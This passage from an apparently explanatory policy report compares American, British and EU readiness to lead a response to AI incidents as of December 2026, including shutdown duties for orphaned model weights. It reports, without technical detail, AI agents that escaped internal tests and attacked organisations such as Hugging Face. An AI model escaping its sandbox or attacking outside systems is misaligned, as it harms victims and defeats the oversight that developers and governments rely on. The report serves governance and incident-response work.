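Finally, a developer may no longer exist. If it went bankrupt, its weights might pass to a buyer or a creditor while former customers kept running their copies. The engineers who knew how to stop those copies might have left. A law could reduce this risk by making the buyer take over the shutdown duty and requiring developers to deposit shutdown instructions with a public body. Cloud providers could also stop copies on their own machines, but someone would still have to find those copies and tell the providers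 which ones to stop.

### Who would lead in December 2026

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, which would cost little. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* compares countries on further signs of readiness: an emergency plan that covers AI, formal coordination between agencies, exercises, and experience with real incidents.

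In the United States, the response to an attack on a hospital would probably involve at least CISA and the FBI, which leads investigations of cyber intrusions. Horizon describes the White House as the centre of the government's AI security work, but several White House offices share the task and their influence can shift quickly. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June executive order, has only a few dozen staff. The Treasury is responsible for a new clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

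It is hard to tell from the government's actions in June who would be in charge next time. The executive order and the accompanying national security memorandum gave no task to the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls, yet Commerce used those controls to restrict Anthropic's models within days.

American officials have done some preparation. CISA ran the government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents, a four-hour simulation with more than 50 experts. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI to existing incident response plans, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology leading the work on guidance rather than commanding a response. *AI Incident Management*, a May presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026), was still "sketching the problem space".

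Britain has moved further towards a public response team. In July the government broke up its technology department and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to The Spectator Australia. The Cabinet Office also led the 2026 assessment of Britain's ability to respond to national emergencies, so it would be the natural lead in an AI crisis. But in August Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body was responsible for working out, across departments, what an AI crisis would require. The national risk register treated AI as a long-term pressure on other risks rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

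After the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister in September. She asked what incident reporting rules existed and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

On October 12 the minister, Narayan, announced a "specialist capability" to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their technology. The Cabinet Office announced the wider package jointly with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, among others (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A team that combined these bodies' expertise could do much of what the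 public lead does in the hospital example. To do the rest, it would need authority over cloud providers and a way to reach them at night.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over developers of the three, but it uses them mainly to enforce rules after an incident. In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's intrusions because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the office's questions included whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A lead responder would have needed that answer within hours, but the office was asking almost three months after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging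 Face attack.

In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The investigations may establish whether the companies managed their risks properly, but a hospital under attack would still turn first to its own country's authorities for help.

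The AI Act also may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents were taking part in internal tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, the EU's main powers over frontier developers would not apply to escapes from internal tests like last summer's, even when the agents attacked organisations in Europe.
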